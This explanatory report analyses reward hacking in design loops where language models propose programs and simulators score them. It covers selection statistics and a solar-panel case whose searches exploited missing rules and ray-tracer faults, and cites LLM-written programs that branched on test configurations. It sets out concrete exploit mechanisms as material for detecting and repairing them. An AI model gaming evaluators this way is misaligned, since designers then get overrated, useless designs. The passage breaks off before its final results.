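# Reward hacking in design loops where a language model proposes and a simulator scores

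## How the loop works and what counts as an exploit

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Researchers know it best from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It also occurs in generate-and-score loops, which are used in engineering design and the search for new algorithms. In these loops, one program proposes many designs, another scores them, and the high scorers become the starting point for further proposals. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a loop an "evolutionary coding agent" when large language models write the proposals as code.

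The proposer is the part of the loop that writes new designs. In older methods it was random mutation or a numerical optimiser; in the loops this report covers, it is a language model. Each proposal is called a candidate, and is either a design or a program that generates one. A simulator, such as a ray tracer, a physics engine or a processor model, predicts how the candidate would behave. The scoring code runs the candidate in the simulator, checks constraints and returns a score. The simulator and scoring code together make up the evaluator. The designer wants a good bridge or antenna, but the loop selects candidates only by the evaluator's score.

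### One pass through the loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of that name and gives its central loop in six lines of code. The code draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database, builds a prompt from them, gets an edit from the language model, applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the result, and stores the new program in the database with its score. Most other systems follow some version of this loop.

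The prompt contains the parent program, several earlier programs, usually with their scores, and plain-language instructions. The user can add equations, code or whole papers. The model outputs an edit, which pairs a passage of the existing code with its replacement. Often the model can edit only part of the file. In *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods for combinatorial geometry problems, the model may rewrite four functions that construct sets of points, while the wrapper, the geometry code and the evaluator stay fixed.

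Next the evaluator runs the new program. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, divides evaluation into three tiers. The first checks whether the code runs and is safe to run, the second checks whether its output is correct and meets the constraints, and the third measures how well it performs. The performance score can come from a simulation, among other sources. The guide recommends a score such as −10,000 for a program that fails the first tier. It recommends partial credit for the constraints, so that a program passing four tests out of five scores 0.8 and the search can register gradual improvement. As a result, programs that break a constraint can stay in the pool as possible parents.

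Evaluation can take a lot of computation. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours on one candidate. Many loops therefore run a quick test first and pass only the promising candidates to the full one. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which searches for rules about what a language model should drop from its working memory, reports that this reduces computation by a factor of about eight. In a design problem, the quick test can be a lower-fidelity simulation, which reproduces the real system less closely.

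The database then stores the new program and supplies the next parent, favoring high-scoring programs. Runs range from a hundred passes to about a million. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 passes each and found that the winning program was usually only a few edits from the starting one (a median of six in mathematical tasks and four in programming-contest tasks). Most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner.

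Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the models, the database and the prompt builder, and the customer supplies the evaluator. The evaluator also runs on the customer's machines, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026). Each customer therefore writes their own version of the component in which exploits arise. Writing an evaluator is not easy. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort in which the experts discovered constraints they had not known they needed to state.

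### How three systems store and choose candidates

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, comes from Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. It evolves one short function at a time and divides its programs among "islands" that develop separately. To build a prompt it picks an island at random and then two programs from that island. Programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the chance of drawing from cluster $i$, with overall score $s_i$, is

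$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where a lower value of the temperature $T$ means a stronger preference for high scores. Within a cluster, shorter programs have the better chance. Every four hours FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

AlphaEvolve works on whole files instead of single functions and needs thousands of model outputs where FunSearch needed millions. Its database also has islands, combined with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best candidate of each type instead of the best overall. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that Google DeepMind has published little more than that, but the open-source imitation OpenEvolve shows how the combination can work. Each island in OpenEvolve has a grid whose axes are properties of the program, such as its complexity and its difference from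 other programs. A new program goes to the cell that matches its properties and replaces the program already there if it scores higher. A mediocre program can therefore survive for a long time if it is unusual.

Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, introduced, discards nothing. It keeps every candidate in a tree, linked to the single parent from which the model wrote it. At each step it computes for every candidate $u$ in the tree

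$$\mathrm{RankScore}(u) + c\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

and expands the candidate with the highest result. Here $|\mathcal{T}|$ is the number of candidates so far, $V(u)$ counts $u$ and all its descendants, $N$ is the sum of those counts over the tree, and $c$ is a constant, which Aygün and colleagues set to 1. The first term favours high scorers and the second favours candidates that the search has neglected, so ERA can go back to any earlier design when the current line stalls.

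These rules treat outliers differently. FunSearch's formula takes the size of a lead into account. At a temperature of 1, a cluster that scores 20 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as any one cluster that scores 10. ERA converts scores to ranks first, so the size of a lead makes no difference. A candidate with an absurdly high false score should therefore take over a FunSearch island faster than an ERA tree. ERA would still rank it first, though, and none of the three systems has a selection rule that can distinguish a false high score from a deserved one.

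### What a simulator leaves out

Every simulator simplifies what it models. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) uses ERA to design three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels, and its simulator makes typical simplifications. The simulator computes the sun's position every six minutes and interpolates the power in between. It divides each panel into small cells and traces one ray from the centre of each, so a shadow counts only if it covers a cell's centre. It follows reflected light for a single bounce, and it ignores the electrical losses that occur when cells wired together receive different amounts of light.

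This matters when a search can place something between the sampled points, though not much for the panels people ordinarily build. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) saw the same problem without any physics when they ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems for *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. Some of the problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, and a checker that tests only a finite set of points can pass a function that dips below zero between them. They list such leaky checks among the causes of what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

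Unchecked inputs are a separate weakness. A simulator written for engineers can work without checking for two panels in the same place or a panel thinner than a hair, because no engineer would enter one. A search may produce such designs unless someone codes a rule against them. Early searches by Brenner and colleagues produced panels that hung in mid-air and structures that avoided shadow by going outside the box meant to contain them, and the team had to add checks against both.

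Some loops replace the slow simulator with a learned surrogate, a statistical model fitted to examples of the simulator's output. A surrogate is reliable only near those examples. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a system's outputs into regions where the evaluator had little training data and its score stops tracking quality. The survey's evidence comes from language models graded by learned reward models, not from engineering surrogates. But surrogates very probably have the same problem, because they are also fitted to a limited set of examples and the search can move beyond that set.

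### Score, true value and exploit

Each candidate $x$ has a score $s(x)$ and a true value $v(x)$, which is how good it would be by the designer's actual aim. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the two the "proxy gap" and connect it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An exploit is a candidate whose high score depends on a fault or omission in the evaluator and falls when somebody corrects it, so a gap alone is not enough to make a candidate an exploit.

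The definition is practical because re-scoring a candidate with a corrected evaluator is easier than measuring its true value, which usually requires building the design. It also doesn't depend on what the proposer intended, so it applies to random mutation as well as to a language model. The drawback is that people can only correct faults they have found, so a candidate that exploits an undiscovered fault looks like a good design.

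Some simulator errors are harmless. The solar panel simulator multiplies the power of every panel by a cell efficiency of 0.12. If the real cells reach 0.20, every reported yield is too low by the same factor, and the order of the candidates does not change. The limit of one bounce understates the yield of deep cavities, where light reflects several times. That error may make the designer miss a good design, but it does not promote a bad one. Leaving out the wiring losses, however, favours candidates with some panels in sun and others in shade. Whether such a winner is an exploit depends on how much of its lead would survive the correction. The definition sets no threshold, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

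Overfitting is a different problem. The evaluator computes the right result for every test case, but the cases are only a sample, and the candidate does better on them than on other cases. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this on programming-contest problems by re-scoring programs on private tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems they compared had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the OpenEvolve system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen. The percentages are rough because there were only 30 pairs of run and problem, but they show that public scores are poor evidence on such tasks. The usual precaution is to use separate data for the search and the final evaluation, as Romera-Paredes and colleagues did for their packing heuristics and Aygün and colleagues did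 for their methods of analysing single-cell data.

Overfitting to a small test set is worth distinguishing from an exploit, even though the small test set could itself be called an omission in the evaluator. Brenner and colleagues, for example, scored every solar panel design on one day, 21 June, in Boston. A structure tuned to that day may do badly in December, but it really would deliver the energy on 21 June, while a structure that hangs in the air without support would deliver none on any day.

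Strangeness is not a sign of an exploit either. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method, from 1969, needed 49. Novikov and colleagues ruled out rounding error by having their evaluator round every entry of the solution to a whole or half number before it checked the result. The method is therefore exact, and anyone can verify it by hand. Designs scored by simulation can seldom be checked so well, so a surprising design deserves more suspicion than a surprising theorem.

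This report divides exploits into three kinds, using its own classification rather than an established one. The examples here come from an imaginary search for bridge designs. In a model-error exploit, the simulator computes a wrong result for the candidate. The bridge's deck might have a gap that falls between two grid points, so the simulator treats the deck as whole. In a missing-rule exploit, the candidate breaks a requirement that the evaluator never checks. The bridge might be strong and cheap but too steep for any lorry to climb. In a scoring-code exploit, the candidate changes the code that computes the score or feeds it false information. The program that draws the bridge might also overwrite the bridge's cost with zero.

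These categories are separate because they need different repairs. The first requires better physics, the second requires a written rule, and the third requires shielding the scoring code from the candidate. The function that dips below zero between test points is a model-error exploit under this scheme, because the code contains the rule but computes it incorrectly. Wang and colleagues have a four-level scheme that runs from exploiting superficial features of an answer to tampering with the test environment. It suits language model training, and its top level overlaps with scoring-code exploits, but it has no separate category for faulty physics.

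### Direct and program encodings

Which exploits a search can reach also depends on how it writes its candidates down. Take a row of ten identical triangular solar panels. Each triangle has three corners and each corner three coordinates, so the row is a list of ninety numbers that begins

```
0 0 0     0 2 0     0.87 1 0.5
1.5 0 0   1.5 2 0   2.37 1 0.5
...
```

This is a direct encoding: each number under search sets one feature of the design. The same row as a program is

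```
def row(spacing, tilt):
    t = radians(tilt)
    panels = []
    for i in range(10):
        x = i * spacing
        panels.append([(x, 0, 0), (x, 2, 0),
                       (x + cos(t), 1, sin(t))])
    return panels
```

and `row(1.5, 30)` produces the ninety numbers. In a program encoding the search edits source code that generates the design or acts as the design. ERA worked in this way on the solar panels: the model wrote a function, the function returned nine numbers per triangle, and the simulator received those numbers.

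A list of ninety numbers and a program that generates the list differ in which designs are a small change apart. To tilt the whole row a little further, a direct search has to change twenty of the ninety numbers together, while the program needs only one new value. Moving one corner of one panel and leaving the other nine panels as they were takes a change to a single number in the list, but an extra line of code in the program. The program can still produce any design, since it can print any list of ninety numbers, but regular designs need much shorter programs.

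A program can be far shorter than a large object it generates. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report a mathematical construction of more than 200,000 vectors that a program of a few lines generates. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a search among programs may favour simple, structured solutions for this reason, and may pass over the many untidy designs that are slightly better than their neighbours but lead nowhere. Such a search still leaves plenty of room for ordinary number-tuning. When Pelleriti and colleagues classified the edits in their recorded runs, the most common type was a change to a numerical constant.

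AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs that search for a design instead of outputting one directly. Georgiev and colleagues gave each search program a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best object it found. One call to the language model can then lead to a search through millions of objects, all scored by the same function.

The risk of scoring-code exploits also depends on whether a candidate is a list of coordinates or a program. A list of coordinates reaches the evaluator as data, so at worst it can cause an error in the code that reads it. A program is executed, and unless the evaluator isolates it, it can in principle interfere with other running code, including the code that computes its score. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* accordingly describes running each candidate in an isolated test environment, and the evaluator in *RadonBench* recomputes the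 result for every returned set of points after the program's allowance has run out.

Program encodings are a kind of indirect encoding, in which compact rules generate the design. Other kinds include grammars whose rewriting rules grow a branching structure from a single symbol, and small neural networks that take a position in space and output whether there should be material there. As with the row of panels, one small change to the rules can alter every part of the design. Unlike a general-purpose program, a grammar of this sort cannot open a file or overwrite a variable in the scoring code.

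## Why selecting for high scores selects for simulator error

A loop that keeps its highest scorers keeps good designs, but it also keeps designs that the simulator overrates. To see how much of each it collects, write the score of a candidate $x$ as

$$s(x) = v(x) + e(x)$$

where $v(x)$ is again the true value, now in the same units as the score, and $e(x)$ is the evaluator's error, which is positive for an overrated design. A simulator is unbiased, in the sense used here, if its errors average zero among candidates of any given true value.

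### The optimiser's curse

Even with an unbiased simulator, the top-scoring design's error is positive on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis. It showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect that option to be worth less than estimated.

The winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score equals its true value on average because its average error is zero. So the winner's average score is at least the best true value available, while its own true value is at most that. The difference is the winner's error, which is therefore zero or positive on average, and zero only if errors never change which candidate wins. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the errors of different candidates are related.

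The effect is larger when the options are closer in true value. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if each option is better than the next by 1, and to 0.07 if the gap is 3. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original paper, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation model. Late in a design search, the leaders are often close in value, which makes the shortfall larger, although leaders that are near copies of each other share most of their error, which makes it smaller.

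A design simulator usually returns the same score each time it runs on the same design, so repeating the run does not average out the error. Chance enters through which designs the proposer happens to write or through the values chosen for the simulator's settings. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies the second case for robot controllers trained in a physics engine, whose physical parameters, such as a coefficient of friction, have to be estimated. Even if the errors in those estimates are unbiased, the best controller in simulation will on average perform worse in reality than it did in simulation.

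### How much of a winning score is error

To put numbers on this, suppose that true values and errors are independent and both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$. The expected true value of a candidate with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a slightly more general version of this formula. It splits any score between value and error in proportion to their variances. The winner among $n$ independent candidates has an expected score of $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}$, where $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution: 2.75 for 200 draws and 3.85 for 10,000. With $\sigma_v = 1$ this gives:

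| Error's standard deviation | Candidates | Winner's score | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

When a design's true value and the simulator's error vary equally, half of the winning score is error, whether the search tries 200 candidates or 10,000. The larger search is still worth running because it finds a better design (a true value of 2.7 against 1.9), but its winning score also overstates the design's value by more.

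Halving the error's standard deviation cuts its share of the score from a half to a fifth and improves the design. With the better simulator, 200 candidates reach a true value of 2.5, and the cruder simulator would need about 2,300 candidates to match that. Under these assumptions, the better simulator is cheaper overall as long as one run costs less than about eleven times as much as a run of the cruder one.

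Many loops compare one new candidate at a time with the current best and keep it if it scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a case where every proposal makes the design worse by one standard deviation of the scoring error. About 16% of the proposals will still score higher, and the error in their scores will average 1.53 standard deviations. On average, these accepted proposals appear to improve the design by about half a standard deviation but make it worse by one. If the loop then stores the inflated score, the next candidate has to beat it, so a real improvement can be rejected.

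### When errors have heavy tails

The normal distribution has light tails, so extreme values become rare very quickly. The result is completely different for a heavy-tailed distribution, where their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose a design's score is its true value plus the simulator's error, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If both are normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is tens of billions of times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10, so a design that scores 10 nearly always combines a high value with a large error. If value is normal but the chance of an error above a given size falls only with the cube of that size, errors above 5 are about eight times as common as errors above 10, while a value of 5 is still some 270,000 times rarer than a value of 0. Almost every design that scores 10 is then of average value with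 an error near 10.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this as a theorem about candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. They assume that:

- value and error are independent, and the value has a finite mean;
- the error is subexponential, which means that when two errors have a very large sum, one of them nearly always accounts for it alone;
- the value's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a factor of $t$ (formally, $t^p$ times the ratio of the value's tail to the error's goes to zero for some $p > 1$).

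Then as $t$ rises without limit, the average true value of the candidates scoring above $t$ falls back to the average of all candidates, so in the limit the search does no better than picking candidates at random. A companion theorem covers errors with tails lighter than exponential, such as normally distributed errors. If these errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the high scorers also grows without limit.

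Searching more candidates can make the chosen design worse well before the limit. Suppose again that true values follow the standard normal distribution, and that errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, which has roughly the cube-law tail just described. On average, the highest-scoring of 200 candidates has a score of about 5 and a true value of about 1.1. The highest-scoring of 10,000 has an average score of about 17 but an average true value of only about 0.3.

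Whether simulators have heavy-tailed errors depends on how the score is built. If the score has a maximum, the error is limited too. A ratio, such as strength per kilogram or output per unit of cost, is more dangerous because a candidate that pushes the simulated weight towards zero can get an almost arbitrarily high score. Some loops have produced scores this extreme. In the circle-packing runs reported in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), false scores passed ten billion, while a valid solution scores about 2.6.

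### A rare loophole and how it spreads

Some faults do not behave like a smooth spread of errors. The simulator is accurate for nearly every design and badly wrong for a few, so it makes more sense to ask whether the search will hit one of those few. If each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one of $n$ candidates does is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.5%, the chance that at least one candidate hits the loophole is 63% for 200 candidates and over 99% for 1,000. An engineer who tests twenty designs by hand has less than a 10% chance of hitting it. This is one reason a simulator can still fail in a search after years of ordinary use.

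The loophole also has to add enough to the score to change which design ranks first. If the simulator has no other errors, the best of 200 designs that don't exploit the loophole scores about 2.7 in the units of the table above. A loophole that adds 3 points would therefore put an average design in first place, while one that adds half a point would often not change which design wins.

Once an exploit ranks first, parent selection spreads it. The settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used, taken from OpenEvolve, allow five programs on each of five islands. The loop has a 70% chance of drawing each parent from the top 20% of an island, which is a single program. An exploit that leads its island therefore becomes the parent of 70% of the candidates written there. If nine in ten edits preserve the exploit, about 63% of the new candidates have it, up from 0.5%. Every 50 candidates, the loop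 also copies each island's best programs to the neighbouring islands in a ring, so the exploit can reach all five in two rounds. FunSearch's periodic restarts would have a similar effect, because they refill the emptied islands with the best programs from the others.

Because the formula assumes independent draws, it also overestimates how long a search takes to find a loophole. Suppose an exploit needs three particular edits, each with a 1% chance. A single draw has a one-in-a-million chance of containing all three, so 10,000 independent draws would find the exploit only about 1% of the time. But if each edit raises the score a little, the loop keeps it and builds on it, just as it does when improving a good design. It then needs about 100 attempts for each edit, or 300 in all.

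None of this requires a proposer that looks for loopholes. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, wrote that nearly everyone in evolutionary computation had seen a search maximise a reasonable-looking score through undesirable behaviour, and proposals in that field came mostly from blind mutation. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) makes the same argument for language models. Its loop searches for fast programs for graphics processors and keeps a new program only if it beats the current one on a fixed set of test configurations. The winning programs repeatedly contained branches that checked for those configurations. This is closer to overfitting than to an exploit, since the measured speeds are real, but selection favours both because they raise the score.

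Ishibashi and colleagues measured how often programs written by a language model were flagged as suspected exploits. The programs had to pack 26 circles into a square, and a second language model inspected each one and removed suspected exploits from the parent pool. It flagged 7.8% of programs in one set-up and 16.6% in another, both with the same strong model as proposer, and none when a smaller model was the proposer. If 7.8% of candidates are exploits, fifty independent candidates have a 98% chance of including at least one. The rates are rough because each set-up had two runs and nobody reports how often the inspecting model was wrong.

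The damage done when exploits spread is less well established. Ishibashi and colleagues argue that one exploit dominating parent selection makes the rest of the search practically meaningless, but their results do not show this. In the runs with the strong model and no inspection, exploits reached the top, yet the best legitimate solution scored 2.63599, the same as the better of the two inspected set-ups and slightly more than the other. Perhaps the good solutions came before the exploits, or drawing 30% of parents from lower-ranked programs kept enough legitimate solutions in the search. They did not count exploits in the uninspected runs, so it isn't possible to tell.

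### Where the model of independent draws fails

A simulator's error depends on the design. The sampling error in a ray tracer is small for large flat panels and large for thin ones, and a search can find the thin ones and stay there. Kwa and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. Let the true value be normal with standard deviation 1, and let the evaluator be exact except for designs with a value between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every true value and have light tails, so the evaluator looks harmless. But an honest score of 10 requires a value ten standard deviations above the mean, while a mediocre design needs an error of only four and a half. The highest scorers are therefore nearly all mediocre. (Kwa and colleagues give their limiting value as 0. By my arithmetic it is 1, the top of the faulty range, but the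 conclusion is the same.)

A language model's proposals are also not random draws from a fixed distribution. Candidates written from the same parent resemble one another, so 10,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent tries, in which case the table overstates both the value and the error of the winner. The model also reads earlier high scorers in its prompt and can copy the trick that made them score well, which has the opposite effect. And a model that has learned from engineering texts may avoid some absurd designs that random mutation would try. The value of $p$ in the loophole formula should therefore be measured for each proposer and evaluator.

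### Experiments on over-optimising a proxy

The best-known measurements of selection against a faulty score come from language models rather than engineering. Gao and colleagues studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences. Then they generated $n$ answers to each prompt, picked the one that the proxy scored highest, and measured its gold score.

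The gold score rose at first and then fell as $n$ grew. The curve fitted

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so the agreement there was a real prediction. The quantity $d$ grows slowly: it is 2.1 for 200 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores.

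Independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, because under the formula for $\mathbb{E}[v \mid s]$ a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues think the search moved beyond the proxy's training data. Heavy-tailed errors could also explain the fall, but when Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of open-source reward models, they found mostly light tails. They suspect error and true value are dependent, as in their example of the faulty middle range. In both Gao's and Kwa's explanations, errors are worse in some regions than in others, and the search moves towards the regions where they are worse.

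Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They varied the number $M$ of comparisons used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew only as $\sqrt{\log M}$, although for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They model the problem as choosing among independent normal variables with limited information, much like the calculation earlier in this section. The model implies that the logarithm of the number of answers worth comparing should grow as $\log M$. Comparing more answers than that risks selecting for the proxy's mistakes.

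These results probably carry over to learned surrogates, but they may not carry over to simulators built from physical equations. A physical simulator has no training data for the search to move away from, and it may be accurate for a very strange design and wrong for an ordinary one with a thin gap in it. As the search raises the simulated score, the true value could rise steadily, or rise until the search finds a loophole and then drop at once. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Aouad and colleagues tested a physical simulator, so their fitted constants can't be used to predict how one would behave. Gao and colleagues also point out that their gold score is a stand-in for what people want, just as a finer simulation is a stand-in for the built object.

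A closer parallel to low-fidelity simulation is *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026), which searches for transformations that help to train image classifiers. It scores each candidate after one pass of training and later measures the result after twenty. On a dataset of house numbers, the quick score correlated well with the final result (0.76). On a dataset of small photographs, the correlation was about zero, and a brute-force search over thousands of candidates had the highest average quick score but the lowest average final result of five methods. The paper argues that language models avoid this problem because they propose only 10 to 270 candidates. That explanation is incomplete, because if the quick score doesn't predict the final result, choosing by it amounts to choosing at random, which should give an average result however many candidates there are. The language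 models may have proposed better candidates. As the paper acknowledges, separating the two effects would still require drawing an equally small random sample from the brute-force candidates and training it in full.

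## Exploits of simulated physics: the solar panel case

The solar panel study by Brenner and colleagues is an example of this kind of selection in a simulator built from physical equations. A horizontal panel catches little light when the sun is low. In Boston at 7 a.m. on the summer solstice, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and the panel catches only a third of the light it would catch if it faced the sun. Mounts that turn with the sun raise output by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 but are impractical for houses and shops. In 2012 the physicist Marco Bernardi and colleagues proposed fixed three-dimensional structures instead, and found by calculation and experiment that these could produce several times as much energy per square metre of roof.

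Brenner and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could improve on those structures. They first gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and asked it to reproduce the results. It found the original simulation code online, got it running, and matched the published figures for a flat plate and for an "open cube", a lidless box whose floor and four walls are covered in solar cells. It also found several small errors in the code, including a wrong ratio of refractive indices for light on its second bounce. The team corrected these errors and started the search from the corrected code.

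The simulator counts a cell as shaded if the ray from its centre towards the sun hits another panel. The direct power of a panel is

$$P = T(\theta)\cdot I\cdot \cos\theta\cdot A\cdot \eta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the sun and the panel's perpendicular, $T$ is the fraction of light that enters the panel instead of reflecting off it, $I$ is the strength of the sunlight after its passage through the atmosphere, $A$ is the area in sunlight and $\eta$ is the cell efficiency. Only the shadow test lets one panel reduce the direct power of another, so every obstruction that the test misses raises the score.

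The language model had to write a function, `generate_geometry`, that takes a dictionary of adjustable parameters. The prompt required the function to return only the triangles' coordinates, without the number of triangles, because the evaluator would count them. Every coordinate had to lie between 0 and 20, or the design would score 0.0 kWh. The published part of the prompt has no rule about what holds the panels up, whether they may overlap, or how small they may be.

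### Panels in mid-air

The first search found designs about four times as productive as the flat plate. The best, candidate 104, had panels hanging unsupported about 10 m up, so that slanting light could pass beneath them and reach the panels below. The optics are correct, since light would pass under a raised panel. The design is a missing-rule exploit because nobody had coded a requirement that something hold the panels up.

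Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed a connectivity test. The test uses breadth-first search, a standard method for finding everything that is reachable from a starting point:

1. Scale the coordinates of every corner and round them to whole numbers, so that corners in practically the same place get the same label.
2. Put every triangle that touches the ground in a queue.
3. Take a triangle from the queue, add all the triangles that share a corner with it and are not yet counted, and repeat until the queue is empty.
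4. Compare the number of triangles reached with the total, and penalise the design heavily if any are missing.

This checks that the structure is connected, but not that it could withstand its own weight or the wind. A large roof balanced on the tip of one upside-down triangle would pass, although a single point could not carry the load. The test also rejects some designs that a builder could make. A panel whose corner rests against the middle of another panel shares no corner with it, and a panel on a thin steel pole has no chain of panels leading to the ground. A thin pole casts very little shadow, so part of the levitating design's advantage may have been real. Brenner and colleagues don't report trying poles.

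### Gaps too thin to cast a shadow

After the connectivity patch, the search again found high-scoring designs, this time made of slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. Several panels collected the same sunlight, because the simulator did not register that the upper ones shaded the lower ones. This is a model-error exploit. Brenner and colleagues attribute it to the discrete steps of the ray tracer and to its floating-point checks (computers store such numbers with limited precision), but they do not show the lines at fault. Two common features of ray tracers could produce it, and both appear in this toy version of a shadow test:

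```
def in_shadow(cell_centre, sun, panels):
    for panel in panels:
        d = distance_to_hit(cell_centre, sun, panel)
        if d is not None and d > 0.001:     # metres
            return True
    return False
```

The ray starts on the surface of a panel, but a rounding error can place the starting point slightly behind that surface, which would make the panel appear to shade itself. To prevent this, the code ignores any hit within 1 mm. If ten panels of one square metre each are stacked 0.1 mm apart under a vertical sun, the stack is 0.9 mm thick, so every panel is within 1 mm of every other and all ten count as fully lit. With sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre and cells that convert 12% of it, a real stack would produce 120 watts, but the code calculates 1,200, which is more than the sunlight that falls on the stack.

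The other feature is that the code tests only the centre of each cell. Suppose a panel one metre square has a hundred cells, with their centres in rows 100 mm apart. Nine slats of solar cells, each 90 mm wide, lie 2 mm above the panel in the spaces between the rows. The slats cover 81% of the panel, but a vertical ray from any centre misses them, so the simulator still counts the panel as fully lit and adds the power from the slats. It counts 1.81 square metres in sunlight when there is really only one. Because the slats are so close to the panel, rays from the centres don't meet a slat until the sun is within about 22° of the horizon, so the trick works for most of the day.

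The two faults need different repairs. Smaller cells would expose the slats but not the stack, since the tolerance would still be 1 mm. Re-scoring a suspicious winner on a finer grid could therefore miss an exploit like the stack. Fixing the stack fault requires code that skips only the ray's own panel, identified by name, instead of everything nearby.

Neither fault does much harm in ordinary use. When the edge of a shadow crosses a row of cells, the centre test counts some cells as too sunny and others as too dark, and the errors mostly cancel. But a search can find the arrangements in which the errors all have the same sign. Other simulators have similar limits. Fluid and structural simulators usually divide space into mesh cells, so they can misjudge a feature thinner than a mesh cell. Circuit simulators advance in time steps and can misjudge an event shorter than a step. Docking programs,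 which estimate how well a drug molecule fits a protein, often replace part of the physics with a fitted formula, whose weakness is more like that of a learned surrogate.

Brenner and colleagues mention a third exploit in their introduction and conclusion, without describing a particular design. Some structures extended outside the permitted box and so avoided all shadow. Here too the optics may have been correct. The designs broke the limit on roof space, so this is a missing-rule exploit if the evaluator did not yet check that limit. The published prompt includes a warning that designs leaving the box will score zero, so the team presumably added or tightened the check later.

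### The patches and what remained after them

The team handled the exploits in rounds. ERA ran a search, and Antigravity and a human expert checked the results for violations of the laws of physics. Antigravity then rewrote the scoring code or the simulator, and the search started again. Rounds like these end when the inspectors see nothing wrong, so they catch errors that are obvious in a picture, such as floating panels, but could miss a structure that gets 5% too much light in one corner.

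It is less clear how the team dealt with the slivers. Brenner and colleagues list "overlap penalties" among the final safeguards but do not explain how these work or whether anyone repaired the shadow test. If the penalty was the only change, the fault in the ray tracer remained, and the penalty only steered the search away from some of the designs that exploit it. The slats in the toy example would probably avoid such a penalty, because they lie above the panel without touching it.

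The searches that followed the patches gave these results for one day, 21 June:

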